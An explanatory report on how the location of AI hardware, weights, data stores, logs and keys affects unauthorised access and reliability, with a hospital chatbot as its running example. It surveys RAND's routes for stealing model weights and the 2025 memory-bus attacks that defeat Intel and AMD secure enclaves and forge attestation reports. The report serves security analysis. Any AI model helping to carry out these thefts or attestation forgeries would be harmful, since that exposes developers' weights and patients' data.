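# How the physical location of hardware and datasets affects access to AI models and their reliability

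## The parts of an AI tool and where they sit

An AI tool such as a chatbot appears on a user's screen but runs on computers in data centres. Those computers are in particular countries and hold particular copies of the tool's software and data. Their location can affect who can access the tool's contents without permission and whether the tool keeps working. Cloud companies, security agencies and lawyers each deal with part of this problem, often as a matter of data residency (keeping data in a named place) or digital sovereignty (a state's or organisation's effective control over its data, infrastructure and services).

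A hospital in Canada might use a chatbot to summarise patient notes, with the model running in a data centre in Ireland on servers operated by a company headquartered in the United States. This arrangement is ordinary. According to OpenAI's documentation for business customers, the company, which makes ChatGPT, offers to store data in Canada but not to run its models there. A Canadian customer who wants a guarantee about where the model runs has to choose a location outside Canada.

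### Model, system and operator

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a specification of how to calculate with them. (Strictly, weights are only the largest group of parameters, but most people use the word for all of them.) *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how laws, standards and academic papers use the term, defines a model similarly, as trained parameters and their architecture. Training sets the weights by exposing the model to huge amounts of text, images or other data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. Both usually happen on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress.

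Training and inference can happen in different countries and different years. Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights, which are stored as a file, to any data centre with suitable chips. The weights usually stay fixed after that. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in, so by default a doctor's question sent this way does not change the model.

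Sun and colleagues call the whole chatbot a system. It includes one or more models, an interface that takes in requests and gives out answers, and whatever else the builder connects to them, such as a database of documents. Much of what a hospital would worry about is in the parts other than the model.

The operator is the company that runs the servers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as an operator if it runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services from it, and notes that an operator's headquarters are not always in the same country as the data centre. A different company may own the building, and another may have developed the model.

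Cloud operators group their data centres into geographic regions, each containing several availability zones. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines an availability zone in *Availability Zones* as one or more data centres with their own power and networking, far enough from the other zones that one accident should not stop them all. The zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart.

### The path of one request

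A doctor in the Canadian hospital opens the chat page, pastes in a patient's notes and asks for a summary. At this point the text is on the doctor's device and perhaps on a hospital server that delivers the page, and normally only the doctor and the hospital's IT staff can read it. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a real set-up of this kind at an American paediatric centre. Staff there sign in with their institutional credentials, the page passes their text to models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the connection works only from inside the institution's private network. The device's location also matters, because OpenAI's residency commitment excludes any transfer that results from the user's own location. If a doctor opens the chatbot at a conference in Singapore, the commitment doesn't cover the resulting transfer of the text to Singapore.

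The text then crosses a network in encrypted form. The companies that carry it can see that the hospital is exchanging data with a certain address, and roughly how much, but they cannot read the words. Encryption protects the text only until it is decrypted, so the location of decryption matters. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses another company, Cloudflare, which the hospital may never have heard of, so that decryption happens inside the region the customer chose. Some hospitals keep the request off the public internet. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, gave its data scientists a private network connection to an OpenAI model on Azure. The group also removed names and dates from the records before the researchers used them, which limits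 the damage from any later leak.

The hospital's software sends each request to an address called the endpoint, and any choice the hospital has about location takes effect there. If the software uses OpenAI's European address, OpenAI both runs the model and stores any lasting data in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. If it uses the general address with no regional setting, OpenAI makes no commitment about where processing happens. OpenAI lists ten regions, but in seven of them, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, it promises only storage, so a hospital's data may be stored in Canada while the model that reads it runs elsewhere. Customers of the healthcare version of ChatGPT can also keep stored content in any of ten places, but OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* limits running the model in the chosen region to the United States and Europe.

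The servers behind the endpoint do the inference. Each group of servers that answers requests needs a complete copy of the weights, and a busy service keeps many copies, possibly in several countries. The hospital cannot reach any of them. It sends and receives text, which is what USCC means by a closed model. Normally, only the developer's engineers can reach the weights, along with some of the operator's administrators if the developer rents its machines. The copies are very valuable to a thief, because anyone who has the file can run the model on other machines without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody can recall weights that developers have deliberately published. The same would be true of stolen weights put online.

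While the model works, it turns the doctor's text into intermediate numbers called activations. Sun and colleagues don't count these as part of the model, since they arise from one particular request and do not persist as part of the system. But to avoid repeating work when a conversation continues, OpenAI may keep a set of them (the "key/value tensors") in encrypted form on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. During that time, data derived from the patient's notes is stored on particular hardware in a particular building. Outsiders ordinarily can't access it, but the operator's systems can. Those systems also handle the notes in readable form during the calculation, since on ordinary hardware a model cannot work on text that stays encrypted.

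Many hospital chatbots also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as treatment guidelines or past letters, and send the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Documents in OpenAI's version of such a store remain until the customer deletes them, and then for up to 30 days more. Hospital staff can reach them through the hospital's account, and anyone who has stolen the account's access key can reach them from any country. A hospital can instead keep the store on its own premises and send out only the passages each question needs. The store and the model are then in different places, perhaps under different laws.

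By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both questions and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or the company judges it necessary to prevent harm. Customers who use a region outside the United States must first get approval for stricter controls, which normally keep the content of conversations out of the logs. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material and has people review them. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can also withdraw the stricter controls from a particular customer for certain models, with written notice, and then retain and review flagged conversations. The regional promise does not cover "system data" (account details, billing and usage statistics), which may go anywhere. The hospital usually keeps its own logs too. At the American paediatric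 centre, Azure retained no queries, but the centre stored every conversation in its own encrypted database.

Backups add more copies, and their location often depends on what the customer chose or overlooked. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a resource belongs to the region where the customer created it, and AWS does not automatically copy it to another. A hospital therefore has everything in one region unless it arranges a second copy. That copy puts its patients' data in a second place, where different people look after the machines.

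Most of these stored copies are encrypted, so who can read them depends partly on who holds the keys. Normally the provider does. OpenAI also lets customers encrypt stored content with keys from their own key-management system, but that system must be the one run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or pass its keys to one of those three. A Canadian hospital that uses this option moves control of the keys from OpenAI, quite possibly to another American cloud company. The option covers content the service stores, but not text during inference.

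The last people on the path are support staff. *Geography and ownership risks for users* (2022), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, tells organisations that are satisfied with where their data is stored to apply the same test separately to where people access it from. Its example is "follow-the-sun" support, in which administration passes from one country to the next so that someone is always in office hours. The people with administrator rights are therefore in three or four countries over the course of a day, although the servers stay in one place. A customer can restrict some of this access by contract. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, one hospital that uses AI to draft replies to patients had human review by Microsoft and other third parties switched off. The study also says that decrypted messages never leave the hospital's own infrastructure.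 That may well be true of the stored messages, but it is hard to reconcile with a model outside the hospital reading them, unless special hardware protects the text during the calculation.

### "Silicon" and "stochastic datasets"

This report's framing of why these locations matter comes from Gillibrand and Draper's (2023) article on legal technology, *Informational Sovereignty*. They argue that a tool's suitability for a community depends on whose information it learned from, not on where the machines are. They concede that there is some risk to "model access or reliability" from the location of the silicon, or of the "stochastic datasets" through which a tool uses data. They do not develop the point.

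"Silicon", the easier of the two terms, means the chips and the storage devices. An earlier workshop paper by Draper and Gillibrand, *The Potential for Jurisdictional Challenges to AI or LLM Training Datasets*, uses it for the physical hardware that holds data, and the journal article refers elsewhere to where "the data and hardware are held".

The article uses the term "stochastic datasets" once without defining it, and the term is not standard. Stochastic means involving chance. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. The model's stored numbers, called weights, are not random. The phrase most plausibly refers to the stored material a tool uses to generate these varying answers, meaning the weights and any linked data stores. This is an interpretation, and a narrower one that includes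 only the weights is also defensible.

One advantage of the broader reading is that it does not depend on where the model ends, which people already dispute. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, told regulators that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of numerical face descriptions. Sun and colleagues use the case to show how much can depend on where that line is drawn. The line hardly matters for theft or flooding, which can affect files on either side of it. A finished model does not need its original training data to answer questions, and that data may be stored on a different continent from every copy of the weights.

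### Two risks

"Model access" here means someone reading, copying or changing a model or its data without permission. If authorized users can't get in, that counts as a reliability problem, as do data loss and inconsistent answers.

If a support contractor with a valid login copies the hospital's retrieval store, including patient letters, that is a failure of access, even though the chatbot keeps working and nobody on the wards notices. A flood that cuts the power to the Irish data centre causes a failure of reliability. Nobody has read anything they should not have, but the doctors have no chatbot that afternoon, and they may have lost the retrieval store for good if the only copy was in that building. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy somewhere else, but this also gives a contractor another copy to steal.

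What the flood affects depends nearly entirely on location, because water reaches whatever is in its path, whoever owns it. Location seems to matter much less with the contractor, who may be in a fourth country and got in with a login that the operator issued. The distinction between where hardware sits and who operates it matters because a data centre in one country is often run by a company from another. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18% of them, which make up 48% of the total by investment value. The estimate is rough, since they could not identify an operator for about half the projects, but it suggests that a country can have large data centres on its soil and still depend on a foreign company to run them.

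A hospital can control both a model and where it runs by hosting it on its own servers. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that did this for 322 users. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 64 rated the platform's speed and reliability moderately or extremely high. But the project required considerable hardware, engineering and energy, and according to the study, a single university hospital cannot compete with the server infrastructure of a company like OpenAI. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on which of the two risks come from where the machines are and which come from who controls them.

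## What it means for a model or dataset to be in a place

Someone who asks whether a hospital's chatbot is "in Canada" could be asking where a copy of the model or data is stored, where chips process it, where someone holds the keys that decrypt it, or where the people with administrator rights work. When a hospital runs a model in its own basement with its own staff, all four are in the same building. Another Canadian hospital might spread them across four countries by storing its chat history in Canada, running the model in Ireland, keeping its keys with a service in the United States, and relying on a support engineer in India overnight.

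The four locations matter for different reasons. Where a copy is stored determines whether a flood can reach it. A thief who copies an encrypted disk cannot read it without the key, so for this kind of theft the key's location matters more than the disk's. Encryption normally stops protecting data while it is being processed, and an administrator can often access both stored data and data in use from another continent.

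Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *DICOMPUTE*. They are engineers at XDC Network, a blockchain project, and want to spread AI work over many independently run machines, so they have to ask which hosts a customer can trust with what. They point out that an institution that runs a model on its own premises gets residency and a good deal of control, but the administrators of those machines can still read the text.

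The model also has these four locations, and its developer may not control them. Amazon's Bedrock service rents out models made by several companies, including Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In each region where Bedrock operates, Amazon staff run an account that the developer cannot access, and AWS copies into it what the developer has delivered. If a copy of Claude is in Frankfurt under this arrangement, Anthropic's engineers cannot access the account that holds it.

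### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is where data are stored, or a provider's promise about where they will be stored. Localisation is a legal requirement to keep data in a country, and sovereignty is about who has control. If a Canadian province required hospitals to store patient records in Canada, that would be localisation, and a hospital could comply by buying a service with Canadian data residency from OpenAI. The province and the hospital would still have little sovereignty, because OpenAI could change its terms or withdraw the service.

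Sovereignty is the vaguest of these words. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what the systems are doing, make decisions and carry them out. A government can have full legal authority over a data centre on its soil but be unable to restart it without a foreign supplier's engineers. Control can also exist without residency. A hospital can keep its records on a rented rack abroad and still control them fairly well if it encrypts everything with its own keys and has its own staff run the machines.

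AI companies use "data residency" more narrowly than many of their customers probably expect. In Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, data residency means control over where prompts, outputs and conversation history are stored, while a separate term, inference residency, covers where Claude processes requests. OpenAI makes the same distinction for ChatGPT. A hospital that asks for data residency may therefore get control over where its data is stored but not over where it is processed.

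### What a regional setting promises

Large sellers of AI models also separate the two promises in their settings. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes independent settings for storage and inference. Google Cloud keeps stored data in the location the customer chose, while the endpoint determines where the model runs. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* describes a Bedrock option that can send a request to any of several regions in the same part of the world, such as the European Union or the United States. The table shows the basic promises as they stood in late 2026.

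| Seller | Where stored content stays | Where the customer can have the model run | When a request may go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, programming interface | Any of ten regions | United States, Europe or United Arab Emirates | At the general address, or in the seven regions that offer only storage |
| Anthropic, bought directly | United States | United States | By default |
| Google Cloud | The location the customer chose | A country or a wider area such as the EU, depending on the model | At the global endpoint |
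| AWS, Bedrock | The region that received the request, with exceptions | One region or one geography | With a global profile |

A European customer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic cannot get a guarantee that it will run in Europe. Amazon and Google sell access to the same models with their own regional options, so where a model runs can depend more on the reseller than on which model the customer chooses.

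A company may also offer a region without guaranteeing that all its models run there. With Google's endpoint for its German region, only some models are guaranteed to run in Germany, and others may run elsewhere in the EU. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, business customers in the Emirates who want the model to run locally can use only GPT-5.2, although OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. These customers also lose image generation.

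Even where OpenAI promises inference in the region, the promise covers only work done on GPUs. Ordinary processors elsewhere may do other work, and OpenAI's example is extracting text from an uploaded PDF. If a doctor in Lyon uploads a scanned referral letter, software outside Europe may extract the text before a model in Europe processes it. Anthropic also warns customers who choose inference in the United States that connected services such as Slack or Google Drive handle data on their own machines, wherever those are.

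Choosing where inference happens can change where data are stored. By default, Bedrock stores a customer's data only in the region that received the request, even if another region processes it. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists models for which Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon keeps all prompts and answers in the region that processed them, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. A clinic that sends requests to an Irish region under the European option could therefore have up to 30 days of its patients' text stored in another EU country, which may be legal but is not what most people would understand by "stored in Ireland".

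Companies offer global endpoints because GPUs are scarce and demand moves around. By default, Anthropic lets a request run in any available geography to improve speed and availability. Google Cloud recommends its global endpoint to reduce errors caused by exhausted capacity, but tells customers with location requirements not to use it, because "you can't control or know which region" will handle a request. Prices also encourage customers to use global endpoints. Anthropic charges 10% more for American-only inference, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional endpoints on models released since March 2026. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* puts the saving from global routing at about 10% compared with staying inside one geography.

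A developer can fairly easily choose a global route by accident. In an OpenAI project with no fixed region, the address can change from one request to the next, so a program can send one patient's notes to Europe and the next patient's anywhere. On Bedrock, when Amazon checks whether an account may use global routing, the field that normally names a region contains "unspecified". A rule that forbids a list of foreign regions by name does not block global routing unless an administrator adds "unspecified" to the list, but a rule that permits only approved regions does. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the list of possible destinations for global routing can also change as Amazon adds regions, while the list for an existing geographic option never changes.

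Anthropic's replies include a field that gives the geography in which the model ran. This is useful for finding mistakes, but it is the provider's own statement and does not prove where the machine was.

### Harder cases

**A model split across two countries.** A language model is a stack of layers, so an engineer can put the lower half on a server in Canada and the upper half on one in the United States. The Canadian server turns a patient's notes into activations, the intermediate numbers of the calculation, and sends them to the American server, which completes the calculation. Both servers process the request, but each stores only half the weights, so neither country has a complete model.

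Information from the notes can leave Canada even though their text never crosses the border. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says that information can relate to a person even in a machine-readable form that hides the connection. The board was discussing models in general, not split ones, but activations computed from a patient's notes seem to fit the description.

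Splitting a model between two sites reduces the risk of theft but raises the risk of an outage. A thief at one site gets only half the model, which cannot answer anything alone. But the tool needs both sites, and if each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, both are working only about 98% of the time. Splitting the model also makes the tool slow, because the halves have to exchange data constantly, and Kakkad and colleagues doubt that this works efficiently over ordinary internet connections.

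A company that uses servers in two countries will more often put a whole copy of the model in each, so that the model is in both countries but each request runs in only one. For this arrangement, Kakkad and colleagues write the residency rule as a requirement that whenever request *i* runs on server *j*, the country of *j* must be on the approved list for *i*. They want engineers to test the rule during retries, sudden growth in demand, log collection and emergency failover, since a rule that holds only when everything works gives little assurance. If no approved server is free, the request should wait or fail. They propose this as an experiment and report no results.

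Suppose the Canadian hospital keeps an encrypted backup of its retrieval store in Ireland and the only key in Canada. The backup is in Ireland in the ordinary sense, and storing it there would probably breach a localisation law that covers storage, unless the law made an exception for encrypted data. But the backup is almost as safe from unauthorised reading as it would be in Canada, because someone in the Irish data centre can copy or delete the file but cannot read it without the key.

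On ordinary hardware, a backup cannot be both unreadable abroad and ready to take over there. If a fire in Canada destroys the hospital's servers and the key with them, the Irish copy is useless. If the key survives and the hospital wants to run its chatbot from Ireland while it rebuilds, it has to let the Irish machines decrypt the data, and it then loses the protection it got from keeping the key at home.

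If someone in Seattle administers a server in Frankfurt that holds patient records, storage and processing still take place in Germany, so a provider that promised German residency has met that promise. But if the administrator can open files, patient text can appear on a screen in the United States even though the database hasn't moved. Encryption with keys held in Germany helps only if the administrator can neither use the keys nor read the server's memory while it is running. American law may also apply to the administrator's employer, wherever the server is.

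Knowing where data resides helps very little in this case, and it is more useful to know what administrators can do. Amazon says that Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, meaning its own staff cannot get at customers' data, but it makes an exception for abuse detection. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon staff may review traffic that its software has flagged. A customer would want to know where those reviewers work, which a regional setting for inference does not determine.

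A data centre on a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and passes over many countries, none of which gains authority over it by being underneath. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming outer space as territory, and it leaves jurisdiction and control over a satellite with the state that has it on its registry. When several states take part in a launch, they agree which one will register the satellite. The law that applies may therefore be that of a country that is home to neither the company that owns the satellite nor anyone whose data are aboard.

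A country has jurisdiction over a satellite it registers, much as it does over a ship that sails under its flag, so jurisdiction does not require territory. A law that says data must stay "under our jurisdiction" might therefore allow storage on such a satellite, while one that says "within our territory" would not. The treaty does not mention data protection, so whether a country's privacy law extends to its satellites depends on the law's wording. The rest of the system, including the antennas that receive the answers, the keys and the operators, is on the ground in one country or another, where courts or intruders can reach it.

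### Whether training data travel with the weights

Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the data may be in more places than the dataset file. If someone can recover a patient's letter from the weights of a model that runs in twenty countries, the letter is in a sense in all twenty.

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered that it is not always, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about someone in the training set directly from the model and the chance of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant. Authorities have to decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use,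 including people who were never supposed to have the model.

This test has consequences for location, though the board did not write it as a location rule. If a model fails, copying its weights to another country also copies personal data there. If it passes, EU data protection law does not apply to running the model as such, though it still applies to whatever users type in. The result can change even if the files don't move, because authorities have to take account of new technology. For example, weights that seemed anonymous when the developer released them could become personal data if someone develops a better extraction attack.

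Two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions about copyright within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The regional court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court counted both the memorised text in the model and the text delivered to users as reproductions. According to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics because simple prompts brought them out. It held that a work that is physically fixed and can be made perceptible again is a copy, even if the model stores it as probabilities rather than as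 text.

The court then ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could presumably comply with the storage part by running the models outside Germany. That would probably not be enough, since the court also held the company responsible for lyrics that appear in answers. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still pending before Munich's higher regional court in September 2026.

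The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, and the place of training decided much of the case. Getty dropped its main claim, about copying photographs for training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). It then relied on the argument that bringing the model into the country was like importing a pirated article, because making the weights in the UK would have been an infringement (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

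The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so a set of weights can in principle be imported. But the claim failed because these weights were not a copy of anything. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, which held learned patterns and features but never the pictures' visual content (Simkins, *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*). In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point the judge said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). That appeal was still pending in May 2026. Because Getty had withdrawn its claim about training, the court never decided whether training in the UK would have been lawful.

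The two judgments are easier to reconcile than they look because the facts differed. The Munich case concerned a language model that produced the lyrics when prompted, while the London case concerned an image model that the court found to contain no pictures. The courts may also disagree about the law, since the Munich court considered whether a work could be extracted from the model and the London court considered whether the weights stored it. Only the appeals can show how much their positions differ.

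In July 2026 the Munich court applied its approach to an AI music generator. The order in LG München I (2026) treats training and storage as separate acts in separate countries. It forbids the company to copy the songs in the United States to train a model or to copy them in Germany by storing them as parameters, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order therefore covers training abroad, whereas Getty's main claim in London had ended because the training took place abroad.

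On this evidence, training data are located where the weights are only to the extent that someone can extract them from the weights. Most of a large training set probably cannot be extracted, so its location is still that of the original files. Extraction is a more serious worry when a hospital trains a model further on its own patient letters, because the memorised text would be confidential and may not have leaked before. Google Cloud includes such customised weights in the stored data that stay in the location the customer chose. The hospital would be sensible to treat the weights as it treats the letters, and to find out where the model runs as well as where the weights are stored.

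## Access by people who can reach the machines

A remote intruder can only get data out of a server through its network connection. Someone with physical access can also take a drive, plug in a device, replace a part or record the signals between the server's chips. For the Canadian hospital whose chatbot runs in Ireland, the data centre's technicians, outside repair crews, burglars and anyone who handled the server before delivery can get this access without a login from OpenAI or the hospital.

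*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. In others, the attacker works through suppliers, bribes or blackmails staff, or gets an accomplice hired. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

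### What someone gains by being there

Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive well, unless the key is stored in the same cabinet and the thief takes the whole cabinet. RAND says the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which it considers an advantage for defenders because copying that much data is easier to notice or block. Sending two terabytes at 100 megabits a second would take nearly two days. But someone inside the building can carry the same amount out on a drive in their pocket, and network monitoring will not detect it.

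The other data are often stored apart from the weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the American standards agency NIST, describes a storage area with several layers, including cheap bulk storage for raw training files. It describes a separate computing area where fast memory beside the chips holds the weights and the cached keys and values of recent requests. A thief at a site that only runs a finished model would usually find no training files. If the retrieval store is in another building, the thief could get only those of its passages that accompanied recent questions.

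Logs are easier to overlook because they often end up on ordinary servers that nobody thinks of as part of the AI system. RAND's list includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a way around the main defences. The list is about model weights, but the point applies at least as well to a hospital's chat history.

An intruder can also alter a machine and leave it running. Guo and Tomlinson cover threats to the firmware that starts a server and to its management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Malicious code in either can remain even if administrators reinstall the operating system. Someone who spends ten minutes with a server, in the building or at a supplier's warehouse, could therefore have remote access to it for months.

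A running server normally holds data in its main memory in readable form. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for more secure memory chips, lists three physical threats to this data: reading it as it passes between the processor and memory, recovering what remains in the memory chips just after the power goes off, and tampering with it. Encrypting the server's drives does not protect against any of these threats.

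Insiders have an advantage because they are allowed into the building and know its routines. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible physical attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Administrators can do much of their damage from another country, but insiders who handle the hardware must be on site, and ordinary login controls do little to stop them.

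### How confidential computing hides data from the operator

A cloud server usually runs several customers' virtual machines at once. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them and can normally read or change all of their memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor can too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the cloud operator from doing this.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors protect the memory of virtual machines from the hypervisor. A small security processor, on the same chip as the main one, creates a random key for each virtual machine. The chip encrypts data before sending them to memory and decrypts them when they return. The hypervisor never has the key, so it sees only ciphertext, and the hardware detects when it tries to swap or replay parts of the memory. The data are readable inside the chip. Intel's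 TDX also protects whole virtual machines, while its older SGX protects selected parts of a program.

The hospital cannot observe any of this from Canada, so it relies on attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it and signs a report containing that fingerprint. The signing key derives from secrets set in the chip during manufacture. The hospital's software checks that the signature leads back to AMD and that the fingerprint matches the program it expects. It sends the patient's notes, or a key that unlocks them, only if both checks pass. A matching fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that it is safe, so a program with a hidden backdoor still gets a valid report.

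Language models mostly run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover GPUs too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines Intel TDX with Nvidia's confidential mode. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The GPU produces its own signed report and releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. The design is meant to hide the prompts, answers, cached intermediate numbers and weights from the operator.

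Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with this protection, the confidential mode, on and off. When they configured the software well, it reduced inference throughput by about 1–3%, despite its earlier reputation for being slow. Poor configurations reduced throughput by 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a hospital chatbot to run without the protection. The study measured only performance and assumed that the system was secure.

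This protection does not stop the operator from switching the machine off. Text saved to a log or database has left the protected memory and needs separate encryption, and a bug in the chatbot can still leak what the chatbot is allowed to read.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead state explicitly that the design also assumes that whoever houses the running machine will not attack it physically. They treat a technician who handles a switched-off server as untrusted, but not the company that houses the running server. In today's clouds, that company usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer must rely on its physical security even though the design treats its software as untrusted.

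### The attacks of 2025

Three sets of results from autumn 2025 showed how much depends on that assumption. Each came from using a device on the connection between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Type of memory | DDR4, the older standard | DDR4 | DDR5, the current standard |
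| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Redirects memory accesses, so it can read and alter data | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| Protection it defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Unlike WireTap, which only observes memory, Battering RAM interferes with it. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance are realistic routes to a server, and that the attack leaves no trace. AMD had already added a start-up check against an earlier attack by the same team. Battering RAM creates its false addresses while the machine is running, which defeats the earlier firmware defences, according to the abstract of a TU Graz talk on the work, *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

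*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, matters more for AI because its attack works on newer servers. The name refers to trusted execution environments, the usual term for the protected areas. The processors in these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext under a given key. Someone who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets without breaking the cipher. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of observation at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

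The attacker needs physical access to a running server and control of its operating system. An outsider who slips into a data centre for a few minutes probably has only physical access. The company that runs the server has both, and so does anyone who buys a server and takes it home.

The damage was worst for Intel. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date and trusted. With these keys, they could sign false reports that made an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, even with a feature that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor. This leak is serious but narrower than the ability to forge reports for any machine.

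Attackers can bypass Nvidia's protection without breaking the GPU itself. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that a GPU's report is not tied to a particular protected virtual machine, so an attacker can borrow a valid report from one GPU and present it for another. Chuang and colleagues combined a borrowed report with a forged Intel one and ran GPU work with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. One of the programs they attacked this way was a chat interface for a language model.

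Suppose the hospital's software checks both reports before it sends a patient's notes. After this kind of attack, the check still succeeds, but the notes go to an ordinary machine whose operator can read everything. The attacker could have taken the key from a server in a garage in a third country. Good guards at the Irish data centre therefore protect the servers there, but they cannot stop a machine elsewhere from impersonating one of them.

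The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against alteration or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It cited a 2021 publication in which it had said the same.

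The designers of secure enclaves do not promise protection against physical attacks. Security specialist Bruce Schneier criticizes this exclusion in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), writing of physical access, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad, McClurg and Woodhead disagree, arguing that the attacks confirm the designers were right to make the exclusion.

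The chipmakers have the stronger case about what they promised, since their technical documents excluded physical attacks. But a customer who hears that the cloud company cannot read its data will reasonably assume that this includes the company's own technicians. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap between what chipmakers promise and what customers assume in blockchain networks, where anyone can contribute a server from anywhere and the attestation report is the main reason to trust it. The exclusion is less of a problem in a large commercial data centre, where far fewer people can open a particular server than can log in to it, and the company can monitor those people with cameras.

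A complete repair will take new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. The older SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack by varying its encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while servers may need a terabyte. Intel says an integrity mode on its recent server processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail does not rely on altering memory. *YAVIN* proposes putting trusted circuits in the memory as well as the processor and treating the connection between them as hostile.

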